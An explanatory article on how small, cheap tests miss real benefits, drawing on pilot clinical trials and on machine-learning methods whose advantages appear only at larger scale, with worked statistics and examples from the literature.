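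A quick test is useful only if its score predicts the result people want. Chen and colleagues' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the small tests did predict what would work at larger scale, at least over that range. But when agents tried to improve a model's score on a single test of whether models obey instructions hidden in documents, they closed 71% of the gap on that test and only 2% on another, and the model got worse on a third. More attempts would have raised the score on the first test without solving the underlying problem.

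Some of the history in earlier sections fits the case for breadth well. Laboratories could test a modified mRNA fairly quickly on dishes of immune cells, so ten laboratories trying different changes in the 1990s might have found a good one years before 2005. Solar panels fit the case poorly, because much of their fall in cost came from bigger factories.

Chen and colleagues expect that some AI safety failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that studying them will take many long runs. They suggest training a model to forecast the results of long experiments, so that researchers can run only the most promising ones. To recognise experiments that succeed only late, such a model would need examples of long experiments that somebody finished despite poor early results.

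## How often a pilot study rejects something that works

Medical statisticians have worked out in some detail how often a small, cheap test misses a real benefit. The test is usually a pilot trial, a small version of the trial that would settle the question. Researchers randomly assign a few dozen people to the new treatment or a comparison group, and then somebody decides whether to pay for the full trial. If that decision is based on how well the patients did, the pilot's false-negative rate, which is how often it rejects a treatment that works, depends on the number of people, the size of the real benefit and the rule for passing.

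### What 60 people can detect

Researchers often measure a benefit in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another. If patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is a drop of 4.5 points, which is modest but which many doctors would welcome.

With n people in each arm, the estimated effect varies from one pilot to the next with a standard error of √(2/n). For a true effect δ, the power is approximately

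power ≈ Φ(δ√(n/2) − z)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the threshold that the test statistic must exceed. At the conventional two-sided 5% level, z is 1.96, and a treatment with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the comparison.

With a true effect of 0.3 and 30 people per arm, δ√(n/2) is 0.3 × √15, or about 1.16. Subtracting the critical value of 1.96 gives −0.80, and Φ(−0.80) is about 0.21, so about 79% of such pilots miss the benefit. Using a one-sided 20% level, which passes one useless treatment in five, lowers the critical value to 0.84. Power then rises to Φ(0.32), or about 63%, and the share of pilots that miss the benefit falls to 37%.

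| People per arm | Missed at the two-sided 5% level | Missed at the one-sided 20% level | Missed if the estimate must reach 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 37% | 50% |
| 60 | 62% | 21% | 50% |
| 100 | 44% | 10% | 50% |
| 175 | 20% | 2% | 50% |

(The true effect is 0.3 standard deviations throughout.)

A failed pilot of this size should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose a treatment has a 25% chance of working, with an effect of 0.3 if it does. If a pilot with 30 people per arm falls short at the 5% level, the chance drops to 21% by Bayes' rule. Failing the easier test at the 20% level would instead lower it to 13%.

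Pilots this small are common. Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, cite a survey of pilots published in 2007 and 2008, in which 21 of 26 tested their results for significance and the median size was 76 participants. At that size, a conventional test would miss an effect of 0.3 about three times in four. But a published significance test doesn't prove that anybody used it to decide what to do next.

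### When the estimate has to be big enough

Some teams ignore statistical significance and pass a treatment if its estimated effect is large enough to be worth having. If the pass mark equals the true effect, half the pilots will fail, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true effect as above it. Larger pilots bring the estimates closer to the true effect, but half of the estimates will still fall below it. The extra people only help to reject useless treatments, 12% of which would pass with 30 people per arm and 2% with 100.

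A team can easily make this mistake by using the effect it hopes for as the pass mark. Setting the mark at half the true effect would cut the miss rate to 28% with 30 people per arm and 14% with 100.

Westlund and Stuart simulated a rule of this kind, running 100,000 imaginary pilots for each of several true effects. The team went ahead if the estimate exceeded 0.25 standard deviations, the smallest effect it considered important. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, gives the results:

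| True effect | Pilots that led to a full trial | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 19% | 19% |
| 0.20 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 97% | 3% |

The 19% miss rate is for treatments with a true effect of 0.50, twice the pass mark. The figures fit pilots with about 25 people per arm, and for that size the formula gives a miss rate of 43% at a true effect of 0.3. The rule works well for large benefits but misses nearly half of the treatments whose benefits are only just worth having.

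Rules based on confidence intervals also have problems. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many studies, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. Sim simulated 20 pilots of 34 people each, all testing a treatment whose true benefit was 10 points when 4 would have been enough. A strict rule, which required the whole interval to lie above 4, rejected the treatment in nine of the 20. In two of the pilots, adding or removing two participants would have reversed the decision. A looser rule, which required only that the interval include some value of 4 or more, passed all 20. But the looser rule makes small pilots easier to pass, because having fewer participants widens the interval and makes it more likely to include such a value.

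### Aborted or underpowered

Helena Kraemer, a statistician at Stanford, made the best-known case against using pilots this way in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues, 2006). The paper argues that the most likely outcomes are that "studies worth performing are aborted" and that the studies that do go ahead are underpowered. Both happen because researchers use one noisy estimate of the effect to decide whether to run the main trial and how many people it needs. They abandon the trial if the estimate is too low and recruit too few people if it is too high.

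The two errors compound. With 30 people per arm, an estimate has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. So if the true effect is 0.3, every pilot that passes overestimates it by at least two-thirds. A team that believed an estimate of 0.51 and wanted 80% power would put about 62 people in each arm of the main trial, which would have only 39% power to detect the true effect. Since 21% of pilots pass, at most about 8% of treatments like this one would pass both trials. A single trial with 175 people per arm would find the benefit 80% of the time.

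Leon, Davis and Kraemer (2011), in *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research*, give an example of how little a small pilot reveals. With 18 people per group and an estimated effect of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 (slight harm) to 1.17 (a very large benefit). By their rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people per group to detect an effect d, which is 12 people if the true effect is 1.17. The interval also includes zero, and no number of people would be enough to detect an effect that doesn't exist. They recommend planning the main trial around the smallest benefit that clinicians agree is meaningful, which doesn't require a pilot estimate.

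Their advice addresses the second error more fully than the first. A team can choose the right size for the main trial without using the pilot's results, but a funder with ten proposals and money for three still needs some way to choose among them.

### Losses over several stages

New drugs normally go through a phase II trial, the first serious test of whether they work, and then much larger phase III trials. An effective drug has to pass both. If phase II has 50% power and phase III has 90%, only 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of effective drugs get through. In general, with miss rates β₁ and β₂, the programme as a whole misses

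β₁ + (1 − β₁)β₂

Most of the loss comes from phase II, which has less power. Raising phase III power to 100% would increase the share of effective treatments that pass both stages only from 45% to 50%, whereas raising phase II power to 80% would increase it to 72%.

Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, simulated how this affects a drug company. They sent 100 treatments into phase II and assumed that 25 worked. Because regulators want two successful phase III trials, the researchers applied the 90% power twice. In their model of current practice, only about 40% of the effective treatments passed both phases. They then tried three other policies for phase II.

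| Phase II policy | Useless treatments that pass phase II | Effective treatments approved, out of 25 | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% power, 5% level (current practice) | 5% | 10.1 | |
| 50% power, 1% level | 1% | 10.1 | −13% |
| 80% power, 5% level | 5% | 16.2 | +52% |
| 95% power, 20% level | 20% | 19.2 | +77% |

Raising phase II power from 50% to 80% led to 60% more approvals of effective treatments. This increase can be calculated without a simulation, since 80 divided by 50 is 1.6. The effect on profit is more informative because the total cost of phase II trials roughly doubled, from $4.0 billion to $8.2 billion. The company still made much more profit because each approved treatment was worth $2.5 billion.

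The result depends on enough treatments working. When Burt and colleagues assumed that only 10% of treatments worked instead of 25%, larger phase II trials were worthwhile only if the cost per participant was fairly low. At higher costs, current practice was best. They also assumed that a negative phase II trial always ends development, although companies sometimes continue after a near miss. The 50% figure is also an assumption, for which the paper cites a review of statistical power in neuroscience.

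Nobody has a good count of the real false negatives. An effective drug that fails phase II usually gets no further trial, so its developers never learn that they were wrong, whereas a useless drug that passes will probably fail in phase III. According to interviews in *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials*, childhood obesity researchers who thought their pilot results were lacking often ran another pilot or abandoned the next stage. But the study recruited only people who had gone on to publish a larger trial of the same or a similar programme, so it left out anyone whose work ended with the pilot.

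### The case for a lenient threshold

Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials*, accept that pilots tested in the usual way have very low power, but blame the conventional significance levels. A pilot doesn't need to be as strict as the trial used to decide whether doctors should use a treatment. A false positive in a pilot leads to an unnecessary trial. That trial wastes money and patients' time, but it will usually expose the error.

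They point out that ignoring the pilot's results amounts to setting an extreme threshold, which passes every useless treatment in order to keep every effective one. With a slightly stricter rule, 35 people per arm and a true effect of 0.3, a team could reject a quarter of useless treatments and lose only 2.7% of effective ones. The team would stop only when the new treatment did clearly worse than the comparison.

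To find the best threshold, Wilson and colleagues used Bayesian decision theory, in which the decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected value given what they believe and want. The inputs are a probability distribution for the true effect before the pilot, the value of each unit of improvement in patients, the cost of each participant, the cost of switching treatments and an attitude to risk. A computer then searches for the sizes and pass marks of the pilot and the main trial that together give the highest expected value.

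They applied it to OK-Diabetes, a pilot of supported self-management for adults with a learning disability and type 2 diabetes. The team originally planned to recruit 30 people per arm. When the funder asked them to consider whether the programme seemed to work, they raised the target to 56, which gave 82% power at a one-sided 20% significance level. The calculation assumed, sceptically, that the programme had about a 20% chance of reaching its target benefit.

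| | Best programme | Best programme with no test in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, people per arm | 41 | 30 |
| Useless treatments that pass the pilot | 39% | 100% |
| Effective treatments that pass the pilot | 89% | 100% |
| Main trial, people per arm | 146 | 110 |
| Effective treatments that pass both | 77% | 75% |

Testing in the pilot rejects 11% of effective treatments, yet slightly more of them reach patients than without the test. The pilot stops most useless treatments early, and the savings make a larger and more powerful main trial worthwhile. If the treatment is useless, the best programme with the test uses about 196 people on average, compared with 280 without it. Overall, by the study's measure, leaving out the test was as bad as recruiting 66 more participants.

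The exact numbers depend on values that Wilson and colleagues chose for illustration, such as the assumption that a guaranteed improvement equal to the target would justify recruiting another 5,000 people. But they varied the costs and the attitude to risk widely and never found a case where it was best to run a pilot and ignore its results. Other researchers have reached similar thresholds using different methods. Burt and colleagues' most profitable policy used a 20% level, and they cite an earlier analysis by Lindborg and colleagues that favoured levels between 15% and 35%.

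The argument weakens if the pilot and the main trial measure different things. Wilson and colleagues represented this as a correlation between the true effects in the two trials. At a correlation of 0.9, the best pilot let through 69% of useless treatments instead of 39%. At about 0.6, testing had almost no value. The correlation could be low because a programme changed after the pilot or because its staff were still learning how to deliver it. It could also be low because of a threshold error, where the pilot is too short for the benefit to appear. In that case, no choice of significance level would help much.

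A lenient threshold can let through a treatment whose early benefit doesn't hold up. Lee and colleagues took a finished trial of community leg ulcer clinics that used four-layer compression bandages and treated its first 40 patients as a pilot. After three months, the clinic patients scored 12.8 points higher on a 100-point scale of general health, where a difference of 5 points would have mattered. The result was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, so a lenient rule would have led to the full trial. Among all 233 patients, the difference after twelve months was 3.3 points and could easily have been chance. The early result may have been luck, or the benefit may have faded. Either way, the two stages would have worked as they should, because the pilot would have been followed by a larger trial that didn't confirm the benefit.

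At least one team has planned a lenient stopping rule. *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth*, the protocol for the waterBEST trial, specifies stopping if the estimated benefit is zero or less. Stopping is also likely if the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval falls below the smallest benefit that would matter for public health. The plan was for 79 children per group, with a target difference of 1.1 on a tooth decay scale with a standard deviation of 7.8. By the formula above, this rule would stop about 20% of pilots if the water had exactly the target effect, and nearly half would continue if the water had no effect. A conventional 5% test on the same children would miss the target effect about 86% of the time.

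### Choosing whom to test

A pilot can also gain power from its choice of patients. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) models a small trial that has to pass a significance test before a larger one can begin. In this model, the best pilot recruits a sample that resembles the whole population when the budget is large, but recruits from just one group when the budget is small enough.

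Suppose a treatment has an effect of 0.6 standard deviations in half of patients and none in the other half, so the average effect is 0.3. A pilot that recruits both groups, with 30 people per arm, has a 21% chance of passing at the usual 5% significance level. A pilot of the same size has a 64% chance if it recruits only patients who respond, and a 2.5% chance if it recruits only those who don't. A team that doesn't know which group responds could pick one at random and have about a 33% chance of passing, which is better than with the mixed pilot.

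The group most likely to produce a significant result isn't always the best choice, because its response may be a poor predictor of everyone else's. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld's solution balances a group's expected benefit, how well it predicts the effect in the wider population, and the cost of recruiting it. They take the significance test as given but don't recommend it. A funder willing to relax the threshold would have less need to be selective about patients.

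### When to test feasibility only

The National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health, a US government funder, tells applicants in *Pilot Studies* to use a pilot to answer "Can I do this?" and leave "Does this intervention work?" to the full trial. A feasibility pilot measures how many people enrol each month, how many drop out, whether staff deliver the treatment as planned and whether participants do what they are asked. It provides very little information about safety. Leon and colleagues calculate that if none of 15 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 20%.

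This advice is right when researchers are still working out how to deliver a treatment, because they cannot tell from a poor pilot result whether the idea is bad or they carried it out badly. It also makes sense when the pilot has to use a different outcome or a very different group of patients from the main trial, since the correlation may be too low for even a lenient test to help.

Very small pilots screen out fewer useless treatments. If the true effect is 0.3, a rule that keeps 90% of effective treatments would reject only 27% of useless ones with 10 people per arm, compared with 45% with 30 per arm. A team might reasonably decide that the smaller gain isn't worth the risk of somebody reading too much into the numbers. Wilson and colleagues have the better argument when the treatment is settled, the pilot has a few dozen people per arm and measures the same outcome as the main trial,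 and the team writes down a lenient rule before seeing the results.

Feasibility tests produce false negatives too. NCCIH suggests setting benchmarks in advance, for example that at least 70% of participants in each arm attend 8 of 12 sessions. Suppose the true rate is 75% and the pilot has 40 people per arm. Each arm then has about an 18% chance of missing the benchmark, so about a third of such pilots would miss it in at least one arm even though the study is feasible. Gregorich (2018), in *Controversies and Unresolved Issues in the Design of Randomized Controlled Trials*, mentions grant reviewers who accept that pilots are too small to measure a treatment's effect but still ask for precise estimates of feasibility.

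Missing a benchmark usually does less damage than a disappointing result because it points to something the team can change. *The Role of Pilot Feasibility & Acceptability Studies in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Neilands, Stewart and Gregorich, 2022) advises researchers who miss a benchmark to interview participants and revise the procedures before starting the full trial.

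## Machine-learning ideas whose benefit appears only at scale

Pilot trials with too few patients mainly produce noise errors. Threshold errors are easier to find in machine learning, because researchers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and check whether the method that works best at the smallest size still works best at the largest. Laboratories can now afford to train networks far larger than AlexNet, but not to test every idea at that size, so they usually compare ideas on small models and train only the best one at full size.

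### How two curves cross

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power law when the model, the amount of text or the computation grows. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponents as −0.076 for the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), −0.095 for data and −0.050 for computation. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the loss by only about 11%. But the laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can fit a curve to small training runs and use it to predict how well a much larger one will do.

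Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor that no amount of computation removes. Suppose that method A's loss above the floor is 1.0 · C^(−0.10) and method B's is 1.5 · C^(−0.15), where C is the amount of computation and the smallest test uses one unit. The two are level when

C^0.05 = 1.5, so C = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

| Computation | Loss above floor, A | Loss above floor, B | B compared with A |
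|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50% worse |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 34% worse |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 19% worse |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 6% worse |
| 3,300 | 0.44 | 0.44 | level |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 25% better |

B looks hopeless in the smallest test, where A could match it with less than a fiftieth of the computation. At a million units, A would need 17 times as much computation as B to match it. Tests at two or three sizes might reveal that B's disadvantage shrinks steadily, but the point where B catches up is very hard to predict. If the exponents differ by 0.04 instead of 0.05, B catches up at about 25,000 units, and if they differ by 0.06, at about 860. Researchers also have to estimate the floor, and a wrong estimate changes both exponents.

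Kaplan and colleagues made a serious mistake of this kind when they advised developers to enlarge models much faster than datasets as budgets grew. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla performed better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traces the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. By its calculations, the Kaplan and Chinchilla recipes are about equally efficient over the range that Kaplan tested and diverge only beyond it.

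### Vision transformers

In 2020 most researchers still used convolutional networks for images, although transformers had become standard for language. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied an almost unmodified transformer to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and fed in the patches as if they were words.

When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, and making it bigger reduced its accuracy. With 14 million images, the larger and smaller versions were about equally accurate, and the larger one did better only with a private Google collection of 303 million. Trained on that collection, the best vision transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet's test, compared with 87.54% for a large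 convolutional network trained on the same images, and it took about a quarter of the computation to train.

A transformer has to learn from examples much of what convolution builds in, such as that a cat is still a cat when it appears elsewhere in the picture. This disadvantage matters much less with 300 million training images than with ImageNet's one million, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson. A laboratory that had only ImageNet could reasonably have dropped transformers for images. But the next larger test was affordable, because a set of 14 million images was public and one rented machine with eight processor cores could train a good model on it in about 30 days.

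Convolutional networks have since caught up with vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernised convolutional design that matched or beat vision transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained a convolutional design from the time of the first vision transformers on about four billion images. It reached 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours of training. Comparable vision transformers had scored between 90.2% and 90.45% after an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours. Smith and colleagues complain that many earlier comparisons used a weak baseline, usually a convolutional design from 2015.

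So transformers could compete on images, contrary to the small test, but their lead was smaller than it appeared in the large one. Giving up on them in 2020 would probably have sacrificed little accuracy on ImageNet. The loss might have been greater elsewhere, since a network that handles pictures and words in the same way is convenient for models that need both.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and emergent abilities

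Chain-of-thought prompting shows a language model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried it on school mathematics problems. With the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, the share of correct answers rose from about 18% to 57%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the share fell slightly, because small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

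A researcher with access only to small models would have rejected step-by-step prompting, one of the most useful ideas of the decade. This mistake was easy to avoid, because a prompt needs no training and anyone with access to a large model could try it in an afternoon. The model size needed for step-by-step reasoning to work has also fallen. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with just 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a larger model's written reasoning, that solved more than 80% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition questions.

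Another 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues collected many abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones, and called them *emergent*. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps usually came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it gets credit only if all ten are right. Its score is then p¹⁰, which stays near zero and then rises sharply as p improves steadily. The score is 0.1% when p is 50%, 11% when p is 80%, and 60% when p is 95%.

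If Schaeffer is right, many apparent threshold errors come from a crude measure, and a small test with a finer one would detect the improvement. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When a model with one billion parameters was scored by its correct answers on MATH500, the trend was noisy and sloped the wrong way, but the probability the same model gave to a correct solution improved smoothly.

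But a finer measure does not always help. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) reported that on some tasks, models perform no better than random guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, whichever way researchers score them. For abilities like these, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) that experiments below the threshold cannot work by definition. Both sides seem to be right about some tasks, and a researcher who sees failure at every model size tested usually can't tell which kind of task it is.

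### How often small models choose correctly

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably small runs can guide the choice of training data. They trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts each, or 1,050 models in all. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. Results from models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% as much computation as the largest, correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

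Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of training several small models on each collection and extrapolating the curves. Extrapolation could in principle detect a crossing, but none of the eight methods made better decisions for the same computation than ranking the collections at one model size.

Many of the wrong choices were probably due to noise. The accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model could vary between random starts with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points, more than the gap between many pairs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used the same models and, for each test, divided the spread of scores between models (the signal) by the random variation in a single model's score near the end of training (the noise). This ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between tests in how often small models led to the correct choice. Neither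 the signal nor the noise alone predicted this well. Averaging a model's last few scores, or dropping the noisiest parts of a test, made small runs more reliable.

Finer scoring also helped. When Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, choices based on small models went from near random to about 80% correct for two programming tests, but stayed close to random for two mathematics tests. Koh and colleagues refined this method by using a leading model's written reasoning as the correct answer and giving more weight to the tokens that model was most confident about. With models of under 100 million parameters, they ordered 80.8% of the pairs correctly, using less than a hundredth of the computation needed by the best rival measure. They left out the hardest reasoning tests, including MATH500, because even the 1.2-billion-parameter models whose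 results they were trying to predict gave noisy results on them.

Poor tuning also causes some errors. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a slightly different learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better. Some reversals are real, though, and can occur with only a small change in model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters learned more from repeating a Wikipedia-based text 36 times than 24 times, while a model with 80 million did clearly better with 24.

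### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues studied which inventions had made language models more efficient. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed recent improvements from a small transformer one by one and found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the gains they could measure or find in the literature multiplied to less than 100-fold at small scale.

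They attribute most of the difference to gains that grow with computation. The main one came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. Together with the switch to Chinchilla's recipe, which contributed another factor of 3.7, the change to transformers accounts for 88% of the total improvement they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

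The factor of 350 is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small change in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

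They conclude that small tests make the most important inventions hard to recognise, and that some algorithms might do worse at small scale and better at large. Neither of their two examples shows such a reversal, though it is possible. In their smallest comparisons, the transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM, and Chinchilla's recipe was roughly level with Kaplan's. A small test would have greatly undervalued both, but it would not have given a strong reason to reject either.

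### Gains that shrink with scale

When the ranking of two designs reverses with scale, the new idea is often the one that falls behind. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten different designs, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. Several designs matched or beat the ordinary transformer when small and then fell behind as they grew. One was the Evolved Transformer, which was found by an automated search. At the smallest size its loss was lower than the ordinary transformer's (2.45 compared with 2.47), but at the largest size its loss was higher (1.55 compared with 1.49), even though it used slightly more computation. The Performer, which approximates the transformer's central step with less computation, was behind from the start and fell further behind. In general the ordinary transformer improved fastest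 with scale, even though it wasn't the best design at every size.

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers use one called AdamW, and inventors of alternatives have often reported that theirs train models twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning all of them carefully. The best alternatives were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, the benefit would vanish in the largest models.

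But the trend may have been avoidable. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup that stayed at about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings were adjusted using a theory of how they should change with model size. With the wrong adjustments, the speedup quickly disappeared. The paper also notes that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation, because the exponents of scaling laws are small. A slightly mistuned method can therefore look much slower than it is.

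Three of the researchers behind the pessimistic result later found a fix. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the overall size of each block of weights, and the size of each update, constant during training. With this change, an optimiser called Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% in its usual form, and its lead grew with longer training. The larger test had itself produced something close to a false negative. The Chinese company Moonshot had already used a version of Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters.

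### What rate of crossing would vindicate patience

The case for patience depends on many new ideas losing the small test but winning at full size, not just on rankings changing often with scale. Let q be the share of early losers that would win at full size, c the cost of a larger test that reveals this, and V the value of a winner. Giving every early loser a larger test makes sense if q · V > c.

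Suppose retesting a rejected idea at larger scale takes a tenth of the compute of a full training run. An idea that makes training 1.4 times as efficient saves 29% of one run, so retesting saves compute overall only if more than 35% of rejected ideas bring this benefit at scale. An idea that makes training ten times as efficient, and that the laboratory uses for ten runs, saves the equivalent of nine runs. Retesting for gains of that size saves compute overall if just over 1% of rejected ideas bring them.

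No published study seems to have measured q for new ideas in general. *DataDecide* gives a rough upper limit for datasets. Let x be the share of pairs that truly change places between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and e the share of comparisons that noise reverses. If noise affects all pairs equally, the share of wrong choices is

x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e = 20%

With no noise, x would be 20%. If noise reverses one comparison in ten, x is 12.5%, and if it reverses one in five, x is zero. The true limit is somewhat looser, because pairs that cross tend to be close together, where noise reverses the most comparisons. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80% success rate that crossings are fairly rare, but they also report that the curves they observed cross often and that they could hardly separate true crossings from noise. Their largest models used only about 44 times as much computation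 as the 150-million-parameter ones, far short of the 3,300 times that method B needed.

There is little evidence on extrapolation across larger gaps in scale. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, found that only 13 had trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and that researchers disagree on how far they can safely extrapolate. Even when fitted curves predict that one method will overtake another, this can be hard to confirm. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes an attempt with small models and up to about 2,000 tokens of text per parameter, but the results were too noisy to confirm the prediction or rule it out.

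Tay's ten designs come closest to a sample of new ideas, and they offer little support for patience, since the ordinary transformer generally scaled best. But researchers had published those designs because they worked at modest sizes. An idea that failed its first small test would probably never have been published, so it would be missing from the sample. To measure q properly, a laboratory would have to pick rejected ideas at random and train them with perhaps a thousand times as much computation, knowing that most would fail again. The largest AI companies may have some of this evidence in their private records.

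A compromise that takes less compute would be to test each idea at three or four sizes and follow up only those whose disadvantage is shrinking. Method B would pass that test easily. But the eight failed attempts at extrapolation in *DataDecide* suggest that it would be much harder to identify from real, noisy curves, at least when the differences are as small as those between datasets.

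## Weak implementations and poorly tuned comparisons

A small test can also reject a good idea because of poor settings or a mistake in the code. A new method often needs different hyperparameters from the method it would replace. Researchers can also make the opposite error by carefully tuning a new method and comparing it with an old one that nobody has tuned for years, which makes the old method look obsolete. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, warns of both errors and lists nine things to tune in AdamW alone before anyone claims to have beaten it.

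Call the gap between a method's score in a test and the best score it could reach its shortfall. Then

measured advantage of the new method = true advantage + shortfall of the old − shortfall of the new

A large shortfall in the new method produces a false negative, and a large shortfall in the old one produces a false positive.

### Why settings don't carry over

Two methods may need very different learning rates because their losses curve differently. Suppose a method's loss near its minimum is ½λx², where x is the distance from the best weight and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so one step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ = 1, a single step reaches the minimum. If a second method's loss has ten times the curvature, the same learning rate changes x to −9x, and the error grows ninefold at every step. If it has a tenth of the curvature, x shrinks by only 10% per step,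 and closing 99% of the distance takes 44 steps.

Differences this large also occur in real networks, which have many weights and many curvatures. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser Lion works best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues show that Muon's lead can easily disappear in larger models. When they adjusted the settings using a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

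### Old methods that nobody had retuned

In 2017 the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, seemed to have fallen behind newer ones. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic search to retune it and two of its rivals. The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A perplexity of 60 means that the model was as uncertain about the next word as if it had 60 equally likely options, so lower is better.

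| Network (24–25 million weights) | Published score | Retuned score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Network found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

On the published scores, the highway network led the LSTM by 13.0 points. After retuning, it was 3.9 points behind. Retuning improved the LSTM by 20.1 points and the highway network by only 3.2, probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well.

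Some of the LSTM's gain came from techniques newer than its 2014 score, including a better form of dropout. But the published highway network already used them, so part of its advantage in the old comparison came from improvements that any network could have had. The search also took a lot of computation, with about 1,500 trials for a typical LSTM. On a third dataset, the retuned LSTM did not beat the best published highway network, though Melis and colleagues had trained it for only about a tenth as long. Soon afterwards, the transformer, rather than the highway network, displaced the LSTM.

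Image recognition has a similar case in ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 that many researchers used as the standard network to beat. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only how the network was trained, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4%. The best recipe took 600 passes through the data instead of 90, so some of the gain came from extra computation. But a recipe with 100 passes, on smaller images, reached 78.1%, more than half of the improvement.

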